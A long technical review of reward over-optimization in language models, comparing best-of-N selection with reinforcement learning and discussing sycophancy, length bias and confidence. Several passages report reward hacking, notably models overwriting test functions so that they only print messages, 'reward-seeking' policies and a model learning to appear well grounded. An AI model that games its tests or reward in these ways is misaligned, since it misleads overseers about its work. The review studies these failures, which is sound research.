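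Formatting may account for some of the apparent decline in mathematical accuracy. In the answer-only test, the top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 points less often than average, but they were also 2.6 points less likely than the rest to put the final answer in the box that the grading program checked.

Declines were also small for image generation. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a vision-language model selected the best of N images for each of 398 prompts. Average judged accuracy was still rising at N = 32. On hard prompts it rose until about N = 120 and then stayed flat. Accuracy fell only on a group of prompts involving new objects, where it peaked at N = 20 and was 0.6 points lower at N = 32.

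### A scaling law for preference data

Gold-model studies agree that more comparisons usually make a better proxy. Aouad and colleagues propose a formula for how much better. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget in nats, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

They derive this in a simplified model. The quality of every possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain then has two upper limits:

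1. **The KL budget.** For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of one that ignores quality gains at most K/t + tσ²/2. The tightest limit is at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. About 2pM of those responses are relevant to the prompt. The best of n normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

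A matching construction uses at most M comparisons to compare every pair among √(2M) responses and identify the best relevant one. With a large enough KL budget, its gain is about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))). Doubling the gain therefore requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

According to the formula, quality stops improving once the budget K exceeds log M, but it doesn't decline. The proxy in the proof gives each response its expected quality given the data, so a response that appears in no comparison gets an average score. Maximizing such a proxy can't reduce expected quality, however large the budget. For quality to decline, the proxy has to give some responses scores that are too high, as a neural network can when it generalizes badly. Aouad and colleagues warn that increasing K faster than log M risks over-optimization, but their theorem shows only that the extra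 budget has no benefit.

The theory is also too imprecise to use for choosing N. For 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data limit is between 6.7 nats (from the construction) and 13.3 nats (from the upper limit), which corresponds to between 2,100 and 1.6 million draws in best-of-N. In practice p is unknown, and a smaller p would lower both ends of the range.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained ten proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by their gold model. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any N. They then fitted a straight line in √log M to these peaks. For proxies with 0.6 billion parameters and no label noise, the line explained 99.2% of the variation. A line in log M explained 99.0%, a line in √M 80%, and a line in M 57%. The fit was similar for larger proxies and for tilting.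 When they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of them, log M fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxies.

This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish about as slowly as a logarithm, but weaker evidence for the square root, because √log M only grows from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range and is almost a straight line in log M. For larger proxies without label noise, tests of predictive accuracy favored the square root. But the fit uses only the peaks, so it can't distinguish between gold reward levelling off afterward and collapsing.

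### Why declines are common in some studies and rare in others

The gold-model studies differ from the studies of checkable problems in several ways at once.

| Study | Parameters of the proxy | Measure of quality | Largest N or pool size | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 3 million to 3 billion | gold reward | 60,000 | 10.0 |
| Khalaf and colleagues | 44 million | gold reward | 12,600 | 8.4 |
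| Coste and colleagues | 7 million to 1.3 billion | gold reward | 12,500 | 8.4 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | gold reward | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| Gui and colleagues, mathematics pools | 1 to 8 billion | correctness | 256 | 4.5 |
| Gui and colleagues, public collection | 1.8 to 340 billion | correctness | 32 | 2.5 |

Weak proxies are the best-supported explanation. In the gold-model studies, quality declined less when proxies were larger or had more training data. On checkable problems, the reward models whose top scores were unreliable also ranked ordinary pairs poorly. In the public collection, ranking accuracy predicted which tasks would benefit from a cap on N about as well as examining the top scores directly. A proxy is weak here if it does the task poorly, whatever its size. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters but still ranked correct programs below wrong ones slightly more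 often than not.

Label noise makes declines worse but isn't necessary for them. The labels in the original experiments had no noise, and gold reward still fell.

The measure of quality may matter too. A gold reward model can detect a small loss of clarity or relevance in a correct answer, while a program that checks only correctness can't. No study has compared the two measures on the same responses, so this is a guess.

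The short range of N could also hide declines, but how many depends on their cause. If the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives an approximate N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

N ≈ exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

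This happens by N = 32 only if the difference in standard deviations is at least 38% of the difference in means. The minimum falls to 30% for N = 256 and 21% for N = 60,000. So if scores are normally distributed, testing a much larger N would reveal only somewhat more declines.

A rare flaw in a reward model may show up only at large N. Suppose the model ranks responses normally except that it gives one response in 10,000 an undeserved top score. Gui and colleagues prove a bound under which such a flaw can change accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at N = 32 and 2.5 points at N = 256. At N = 60,000, nearly every set of responses would contain one with the undeserved score. The studies of checkable problems would not have detected this flaw.

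Scoring a much larger pool of answers to checkable problems with a strong reward model would help to separate these explanations. This needn't take much compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and a hundred problems would be enough to detect a large decline.

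## Measured curves of sycophancy, length and confidence

Researchers have tested sycophancy, length and confidence over a much narrower range of optimization pressure than answer quality. Two of the main best-of-N tests of sycophancy stopped at 32 draws, or about 2.5 nats, and researchers reported no turning point in any of the experiments below. Whether these behaviors increase or decrease depends on the prompt, the reward model and probably the optimization method.

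### Prompts where the reward favors agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the mean reward gap predicts how best-of-N changes sycophancy. Their prompts were factual questions in which the user either suggests an answer or disputes the model's answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to check the facts and correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

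The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so a larger reward model didn't help, at least in this range of sizes. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed an answer than when the user suggested one.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N to responses that a different model wrote without instructions to agree or disagree. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the rest. They report only these directions in the text, not the rates or the largest N. The gap was measured on one model's instructed responses but correctly predicted the trend in another model's uninstructed ones, so it must largely reflect the reward model rather than the quirks of one generator.

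The 30–40% figure itself is less certain. A model told to support the user probably also writes in a warmer and more assured style, and a reward model may score that style higher whatever the answer is. Shapira and colleagues raise this problem but didn't control for length or sentiment. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief. In one of the three prompts whose reward distributions they plot, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses that it is blue.

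They proved that a reversal is possible, and their plots of skewed scores make it plausible, but they didn't observe one. The trends they report are averages over many prompts, which could hide reversals on single prompts. They also compared the exponential moments of the two groups at values of β from 1 to 100, where a change in the sign of the difference would mean that the tilted policy crosses its baseline. With only 64 responses in each group, however, the comparison at large β depends almost entirely on the highest score in each. At β = 100, a response that scores 0.1 points higher than another gets about 22,000 times its weight.

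Finally, Shapira and colleagues compared the model they had used for best-of-N with a public version of it trained with PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts, even though best-of-N had made sycophancy less common on the negative-gap prompts, which were the majority in the first test. A few large increases may have outweighed many small decreases, or the developers of the PPO version may have used a different reward. A single before-and-after comparison can't show a turning point.

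### The same reward under best-of-N and reinforcement learning

The first evidence that the two methods can move sycophancy in opposite directions came from models that are now long out of date. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

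- *Feedback sycophancy* is how much more positive the model's comments on an argument are when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- *Answer sycophancy* is how much the model's accuracy changes when the user states a belief about the answer.
- *Mimicry sycophancy* is how often the model repeats a user's mistake, here naming the wrong author of a poem, without correcting it.

Best-of-N lowered answer and mimicry sycophancy. It raised feedback sycophancy, according to the summary that accompanied *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* on the Alignment Forum. Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, which used the same reward model. The choice of method may not fully explain why mimicry sycophancy fell in one case and rose in the other, because the training run started from a different model and used its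 own mix of prompts.

Sharma and colleagues suggest the results were mixed because sycophancy is only one of several features that raise the reward model's score. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset in terms of 23 features, then used the descriptions to predict which response people preferred. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but people also favored truthful responses, all else being equal.

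A reward can still be biased toward agreement even if sycophancy falls under best-of-N. Sharma and colleagues made a second scorer from the same reward model by adding an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. The original consistently selected more sycophantic responses than this version did.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar contrast with open models. They asked OpenChat-3.5 to comment on poems that the user said they liked, said they disliked, or gave no opinion on. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The *positivity gap* is how often the comments on a poem the user likes are more positive than those made when the user gives no opinion, minus the same frequency for a poem the user dislikes. The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the user's opinion and near zero for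 one that ignores it.

When Papadatos and Freedman selected responses with the Starling reward model (Starling-RM), the positivity gap clearly shrank as N grew. Yet Starling-LM, which its developers trained from OpenChat-3.5 using Starling-RM, had a slightly larger gap than the original model.

The evidence that training increased sycophancy is weaker than the evidence that best-of-N decreased it. In a test with 200 poems, Starling-LM's comments were more positive than its neutral ones for 70% of poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 points. The comparison with OpenChat-3.5 used only 100 poems. At rates like these, assuming independent errors, the 95% margin on one model's gap is about 10 points, and two models' gaps would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be clear. GPT-4's judgments also added noise. In a trial with 20 poems, its verdict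 changed 17.5% of the time when the two comments swapped places, so Papadatos and Freedman ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Training against Starling-RM may therefore have had no effect on sycophancy, but even no effect would differ from the clear decrease under best-of-N.

| Reward model | Behavior | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's (Sharma and colleagues) | feedback sycophancy | rose | rose |
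| Claude 2's (Sharma and colleagues) | mimicry sycophancy | fell | rose |
| Claude 2's (Sharma and colleagues) | answer sycophancy | fell | no increase reported |
| Starling-RM (Papadatos and Freedman) | feedback sycophancy | fell | slightly higher, perhaps by chance |
| UltraRM (Papadatos and Freedman) | feedback sycophancy | rose | not tested |

UltraRM, in the last row, has 13 billion parameters. Its training data included both human and AI-generated preferences, whereas Starling-RM's included only AI-generated ones. With UltraRM, OpenChat-3.5's positivity gap grew as N increased to 32. Papadatos and Freedman say their Starling-RM result contradicts that of Sharma and colleagues, but the two studies used different reward models, and the same behavior can rise under one reward and fall under another.

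Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training can raise or lower the rate of inappropriate agreement, depending on the reward. They picked 20 values at random, such as "self-expression" and "clinical precision", and trained models with GRPO on grading instructions that either emphasized or suppressed one value. After 1,000 steps, some models agreed inappropriately more often than the neutral baseline of 37.9%, and others less often. Emphasizing self-expression led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, while emphasizing clinical precision led to less. These results compare different rewards at the same step, so they aren't evidence of a reversal as pressure on one reward grows.

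### Selection from 4,096 responses

Sharma and colleagues also ran best-of-N at a much larger N, using a policy they instructed to be sycophantic. They collected 266 common misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses to each, or about 7.3 nats. Selecting responses with the Claude 2 reward model reduced sycophancy on average. For the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, about 75% of the selected responses were still sycophantic at N = 4,096.

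An ideal scorer that always ranks a truthful response above a sycophantic one served as a comparison. It still returned sycophantic responses for about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, because none of the responses sampled for them was truthful. For about half of the hardest misconceptions, then, the sample contained a truthful response, but the Claude 2 reward model gave a sycophantic one the top score.

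In a related test, the Claude 2 reward model preferred a sycophantic response over a short, plain correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained the mistake, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic response 45% of the time. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 according to an earlier reward model, while the corrections were not filtered this way. The percentages therefore don't show which kind of response scores higher on average.

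### Measures that can reverse on their own

Measures of feedback and answer sycophancy compare the model's behavior on two versions of a prompt. These measures can reverse direction under best-of-N even when the model improves steadily on both versions.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are correct, but only 10% are correct when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the reward model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, best-of-N returns a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.5^N without the suggestion and 1 − 0.9^N with it.

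| N | Correct without a suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 60 points |
| 8 | 99.6% | 57% | 43 points |
| 32 | nearly 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The difference between the two accuracies measures the harm done by the user's suggestion, and a researcher could reasonably report it as sycophancy. It grows until N = 3 and then almost disappears. Correct answers are rarer after a wrong suggestion, so accuracy increases more slowly, which is enough to produce the reversal. Researchers who find a reversal in a measure like this should check the two accuracies separately before attributing it to the reward model.

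The shape transfer theorem doesn't directly apply to the positivity gap. The theorem covers only a single selected response, but each comparison used to measure the gap involves two responses, and best-of-N selects both.

Researchers often measure sycophancy by how often a model changes its answer after a user makes a claim. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate depends both on how far the claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its first answer, and that post-training changes the firmness much more than the effect of the claim. A training run could therefore raise or lower the measured rate without much changing how the model responds to the user's opinion.

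Mimicry is measured simply by how often it occurs, so its opposite movements under best-of-N and reinforcement learning are easier to interpret than those of the positivity gap. The test by Shapira and colleagues also measures a simple frequency, the share of selected responses that agree with a false belief.

### A length penalty that changed confidence

Reward models often favor long responses, so developers sometimes subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what else such a penalty changes. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO for 600 steps on the reward

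reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

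Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam didn't change, and the model didn't become significantly more likely to change its answers to suit the user. Training without the penalty (λ = 0) left stated confidence and trivia accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that when a developer removes one bias from a reward, optimization exploits another. In their account, reward models favor confident text, and a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up words. A simpler explanation is that at λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens adds 2.7 points of reward, so the model gains from dropping hedges even if the reward model's score doesn't depend on confidence.

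The covariance formula from the theory of tilting helps to separate these accounts. Under weak pressure, the change in confidence is approximately

β × (covariance of confidence with the score − λ/100 × covariance of confidence with length)

If confident responses tend to be shorter, the second covariance is negative and the penalty raises confidence. With λ = 0, only the first covariance matters, and confidence barely moved. The score could be unrelated to confidence, which would support the simpler explanation. But the score could also increase with both confidence and length, and the two effects could cancel because longer responses contain more hedges. The penalty would then disrupt that balance, as Lamparth and colleagues propose. Comparing the scores of confident and hedged responses of equal length would help distinguish these explanations.

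Either way, the experiment varied the penalty, not the amount of training. It shows that making a reward less favorable to one behavior can make another more common, but not how confidence changes as pressure on a fixed reward grows.

A length penalty might also make open-ended responses more supportive of people who are in the wrong. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had asked Reddit users whether they were at fault in a personal conflict and been told that they were. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked the models for a simple verdict instead, the verdicts had no reliable association with length. The GRPO runs showed no clear change in a different measure of sycophancy.

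### Why zero correlation is not enough

A developer can also estimate how reward depends on length and remove that dependence, rather than subtract a fixed penalty. Lamparth and colleagues tested one such published correction on five reward models. It worked well by the usual standard on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The average absolute correlation between reward and length, computed over responses to all prompts together, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

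But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues computed the correlation within each prompt, the four leading reward models all favored shorter responses after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was larger in magnitude than before the correction. On grade-school math problems, all five reward models favored longer responses within a prompt after the correction, the four leading ones more strongly than before.

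The correlation over all prompts can be zero while every single prompt has a strong length bias. In this example, each of two prompts has two responses:

| | Shorter response | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 tokens, score 0.5 | 300 tokens, score −0.5 |
| Prompt B | 300 tokens, score 1.5 | 500 tokens, score 0.5 |

Over all four responses, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero, but the shorter response wins on both prompts. In general,

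overall covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' average lengths and average scores

If prompts that call for longer responses also receive higher scores, the second term is positive, so a correction that brings the total to zero must make the first term negative. The AlpacaEval results fit this pattern. On mathematics problems, the second term may be negative, because harder problems need longer solutions and models solve them less often. The correction would then leave a preference for longer responses within each problem.

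The effect on the quality of selected responses was mixed. On AlpacaEval, their length-adjusted win rate against a comparison model fell in two cases and rose in two. On the mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one reward model.

The highest scores can be biased even when the correlation within a prompt is zero. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are long. All the short ones score 0, 99% of the long ones score about −0.03, and the remaining 1% score 3. Long and short responses then have the same average score, so the correlation between being long and the score is zero. But the responses rank in the same order as in the opening case, so best-of-N almost always returns a short response at N = 7 and a long one at N = 1,000.

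A correlation depends on all the responses, while best-of-1,000 depends mostly on the top thousandth. Tilting the policy on the same scores has a different effect. It makes long responses more common at every positive β, because the two averages are equal and only the long responses vary in score. Their share is 54% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2.

### The missing turning points

A brief search found no published curve in which refusal, hedging, length, deception or sycophancy clearly reverses direction as N, β or KL divergence grows within one method. This is only weak evidence that such reversals are rare, because few experiments could have detected one.

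In the outlier example, prevalence peaks at 96% and falls to 85% by N = 32, a drop that a test with 300 prompts would probably detect. If the outliers are ten times rarer, prevalence falls only from just over 99% to 98% by the same point, which the same test would probably miss. The published curves up to N = 32 can therefore rule out only reversals that start early.

The test with 4,096 responses was large enough to reveal a later reversal, but it started from a policy that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. A behavior that nearly all responses show from the start can hardly become more common before it declines.

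Researchers have also rarely measured these behaviors in optimized responses. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning, and none had measured confidence in the optimized model's responses.

The missing curves would take fairly little work to produce for best-of-N, because studies of answer quality have already generated large pools of scored responses. Someone would only have to label a random sample and the few hundred highest-scoring responses for the behavior in question. The random sample gives the curve at small N, and the highest-scoring responses determine it at large N.

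## Why reinforcement learning can move a behavior differently from best-of-N

In some of the experiments above, sycophancy fell under best-of-N but rose after reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Even an ideal training run follows the tilted policy rather than best-of-N, and real training departs from this ideal in several ways.

### Training time in the place of β

An ordinary gradient step changes a model's parameters in the direction that raises average reward fastest. A *natural gradient* step does the same but measures the size of a change by how far the policy's probabilities move, not its parameters. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the resulting update for a policy with a separate adjustable number, or logit, for every possible response. Each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η × (reward − average reward)), where η is the learning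 rate, and then rescales. The average is the same for all responses, so it cancels. After K steps, the policy is

base probability × exp(ηK × reward), rescaled

This is the tilted policy with β = ηK. There is no KL penalty, so the length of training alone sets the pressure. A behavior can reverse during a run even though the reward never changes. In the outlier example, where half of all responses show the behavior and 1% of the others score 3, prevalence at a learning rate of 0.1 would rise until step 13, return to its baseline around step 23 and fall to 3% by step 40.

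A KL penalty leaves the path unchanged but stops the policy partway along it. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) describes natural gradient training with a penalty as movement along a single family of tilted policies. After training time t, the tilt is β × (1 − exp(−t/β)), where β is the penalty's setting, which the tilt approaches as training continues. In the outlier example, a run with β = 1 ends at 70%, just before the turning point. A run with β = 4 passes both the turning point and the baseline crossing and ends near 3%.

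The penalty limits how far the policy moves only if its reference stays fixed. Some developers train in rounds and measure the penalty from the latest model each time. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which is about image generators, shows that the tilts then add up, so K rounds at β are equivalent to one run at Kβ. With β = 0.5 in the outlier example, prevalence is 61% after one round, 70% after two and 20% after six, although no single round applies strong pressure.

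### Ordinary gradients and rare responses

Most training uses something closer to ordinary gradients. For a policy with one logit per response, an ordinary step changes each logit by

η × probability × (reward − average reward)

The extra factor of probability makes rare responses slow to grow. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with the probabilities and scores of the outlier example. Under the natural gradient, the outlier's logit at first grows five times as fast as the logit of the response with the behavior. Under the ordinary gradient, it at first grows only one-twentieth as fast as that logit. The behavior's prevalence peaks at 71% after 1.3 units of training time under the natural gradient, but at about 99.5% after more than 200 units under the ordinary gradient. In the second case, the behavior stays almost universal for a long time before it disappears.

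*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that delays like this can last exponentially many steps with ordinary gradient methods, because they make little progress while the best action's probability is close to zero. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the reward under the current policy, with any KL penalty included in the reward. Learning therefore slows whenever nearly all responses score about the same, so a plateau is weak evidence that a behavior has settled.

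Ordinary gradients can also change a behavior that has no effect on reward. If two responses have equal scores, tilting and best-of-N both preserve the ratio of their probabilities, but an ordinary gradient gives the more common one a larger update. In the model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a KL penalty leaves only the valid strategies that had the largest initial probability. A habit that happens to accompany the most common good answer would become more common along with it.

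These calculations use exact averages, but a real run learns only from the responses it samples. If outliers make up 0.5% of responses and a run draws eight responses to a prompt at a time, 96% of the groups contain no outlier. A run that samples a prompt 10,000 times has a 1% chance of finding a response with a probability of one in a million, unless training on other responses makes it more likely. Limited exploration can therefore prevent a reversal that the exact tilt predicts. This protection may not last, because a longer run or a higher sampling temperature could uncover the response.

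### Habits that carry over between prompts

Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but reinforcement learning changes parameters that all prompts share, so reward earned on one prompt can change behavior on another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models this with a policy that uses the same list of strategies on every prompt. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check that an answer is correct.) Natural gradient training for time τ multiplies each strategy's probability by exp(τ × fitness), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A strategy's fitness is its average success over all training prompts.

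Reinforcement learning and best-of-N can move sycophancy in opposite directions even when the reward contains no errors. Suppose a model defers to the user half the time and works out the answer itself the other half. The user is right on 80% of the training prompts, so deferring succeeds 80% of the time. Working out the answer succeeds 60% of the time, whether or not the user is right. By τ = 10, reinforcement learning has raised deferring from 50% to 88%, including on prompts where the user is wrong and deferring never earns reward. On those prompts, best-of-7 with the same base policy and reward lowers deferring from 50% to 6%.

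The outcome depends on the mix of training prompts. If the user is right on only half of them, deferring is less successful than working out the answer, and training lowers the deference rate to 27% by τ = 10. Consistent with this, in the arithmetic runs of Soubki and colleagues, wrong hints had almost no effect at the end of training when hints had rarely been right. A developer who tests best-of-N on prompts where the user holds a false belief therefore learns little about how training on ordinary prompts will change the same behavior.

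Liu proves that sharing is necessary for this kind of harm. If each prompt had its own independent policy, exact gradient training would never lower the success rate on any prompt. With sharing, any update that raises average success must lower success on at least one prompt if each strategy is the only one that can solve some of the prompts. This condition is strong, and Liu gives a counterexample in which a strategy that does nearly as well as the specialists on every prompt can become more likely without lowering success on any of them.

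Liu reanalyzed published results for a 7-billion-parameter model before and after GRPO on competition mathematics, and the pattern is consistent with such losses. The measure was the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, which is also the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect scorer. The trained model led by 14.9 percentage points at k = 1 and 3.0 points at k = 64, then trailed by 0.8 points at k = 256. The last difference is small, but the shrinking lead suggests that a trained model can be better for a single answer without being a better starting point for selecting among many answers.

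Transfer between tasks also matters in *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of *reward-seeking*. A policy is reward-seeking if it habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. In each training environment, the toy model tracks how often the policy reasons this way, how well it performs when it does, and how well it performs when it doesn't. Training improves performance both with and without this reasoning, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses that approach.

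In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more successful than the ordinary skill and that skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if reward-seeking improves much faster. If it starts slightly behind but improves faster, its share could fall at first and then rise. With many environments, gains in one carry over to the others. A general habit of working out what the grader wants may carry over better than task-specific skills, so a greater variety of environments favors it. In the simulations, the less common reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to take over, and the relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic scales.

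Nobody has tested these predictions on a language model, and the author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task doesn't help the reward-seeking version of the policy at all. A commenter on the post objected that the toy model also attaches no penalty to skills. If reward-seeking merely adds a step on top of ordinary skill, training might develop the ordinary skill further instead.

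### Behaviors that training reaches in steps

Best-of-N can return only responses that the base policy produces. As Wahi points out, training can make the policy produce responses that were practically impossible before. Suppose an exploit requires three unusual choices, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The full exploit has a probability of one in a billion, so best-of-N would need about 700 million draws for an even chance of finding it. If the first choice alone earns some extra reward, training can make it common, then find the second among a few thousand responses, and then the third. Without partial rewards, training is unlikely to find the exploit either.

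The clearest reversal of an unwanted behavior in a published training run comes from Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems using GRPO. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested it. In all five random seeds for each model, the runs went through the same phases:

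| Training steps | Attempts to rewrite the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | common | mostly failed, because the new tests still checked the program's answers |
| about 10 to 25 | less common | the models tried to solve the problems, with little success |
| after about 25 | dominant | succeeded, because the new tests only printed messages |

We would expect this pattern from the outlier example with the labels swapped. Most rewrites failed at first, so rewriting earned less on average than attempting a solution. A few rewrites may have earned full marks, and as their share of all rewrites grew, the average reward for rewriting would have overtaken the average for honest attempts. Wu and Tang suggest instead that the models learned what a passing program looks like by attempting honest solutions. If the first explanation is right, rewrites that only print messages should already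 make up a growing share of all rewrites during the middle phase.

Wu and Tang also varied how much reward honest solutions could earn. When the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but the smaller model did. Limiting how many correct solutions could contribute to each update made both models return to rewriting tests sooner. Under an exact tilt, easier problems would delay the return but not prevent it if some honest attempts still failed, because a successful rewrite always earns full marks. The 4-billion-parameter model may have stopped producing rewrites before it found one that worked, or the run may have been too short for the return to appear.

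Not every change of direction during training is a turning point of this kind. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained to pick the better of two research ideas and rewarded for using the right format and making the right choice. Near step 24,000, its responses suddenly grew much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, with no reasoning, and the reward recovered. On the ideal path, average reward never falls, because its slope is the variance of the reward. The temporary drop therefore suggests unstable training, although the final state is consistent with the reward, since the short answers earn just as much.

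Accuracy can also rise and then fall without a matching fall in reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the training reward and accuracy on held-out questions rose together at first, but accuracy later fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the reward was about 0.50. The model had learned to look busy, well formatted and well grounded, which the reward favored. Doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent the decline.

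### Changing the reward model or the starting point

Developers often collect new preferences on the latest model's responses and retrain the reward model. A behavior may then reverse because the reward has changed, not because pressure has grown. In the ideal case, training for β₁ on a first reward and then continuing for β₂ on a second gives

base probability × exp(β₁ × first reward + β₂ × second reward), rescaled

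The first reward model's errors stay in the exponent unless the second one penalizes them. Restarting from the base policy removes them.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a 410-million-parameter policy, much smaller proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They ran four rounds and collected new comparisons for 1,000 prompts in each. Overoptimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds. Training each new proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Restarting from the base policy was reliable, while policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimization, as the formula suggests. The diminishing gains cast doubt on the extrapolation from Gao and colleagues' formula, in which k fresh proxies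 make the peak k times as high.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage of training can make later stages less safe. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on preference comparisons labeled by an AI model, keeping each a different distance from the original, and then trained all three against an ensemble of small reward models on grade-school math. Their measure of hacking was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

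The evidence for this is weak. Three values fall into any given order one time in six by chance. The setting that controlled caution in the first stage also set the penalty in the second, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The measure counts only moments when the proxy reward minus accuracy, each relative to its starting value, is positive. This difference was mostly negative, and it reached −3 million for the least conservative version, which suggests division by a starting accuracy of almost zero. The proposed cause, that conservative training makes responses less varied, also fails. All three versions had nearly the same entropy before the second stage, and the proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with conservatism.

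### Simulated agents and the geometry of a reversal

Earlier work studied agents that act over many steps in simulated environments. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, regulating blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related one, and some measured a goal in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by two to four orders of magnitude. In separate tests, they varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

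True reward fell with greater capability for five of the nine proxies, and in four of these the fall was sudden. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp indefinitely. This kept average speed high because the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving fast. The change was hard to predict from the gradual trends among smaller networks. Pan and colleagues also tested methods for detecting such policies by comparing them with a trusted one, and every method did poorly on at least one task.

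Most of these results compare separately trained networks of different sizes, so they aren't turning points in β. The exception is Riverraid, where true reward rose and then fell as a single kind of agent trained for longer. The traffic result does show a difference from best-of-N, because a larger network can represent policies that a smaller one can't, while selecting among a fixed model's samples doesn't change which policies that model can represent.

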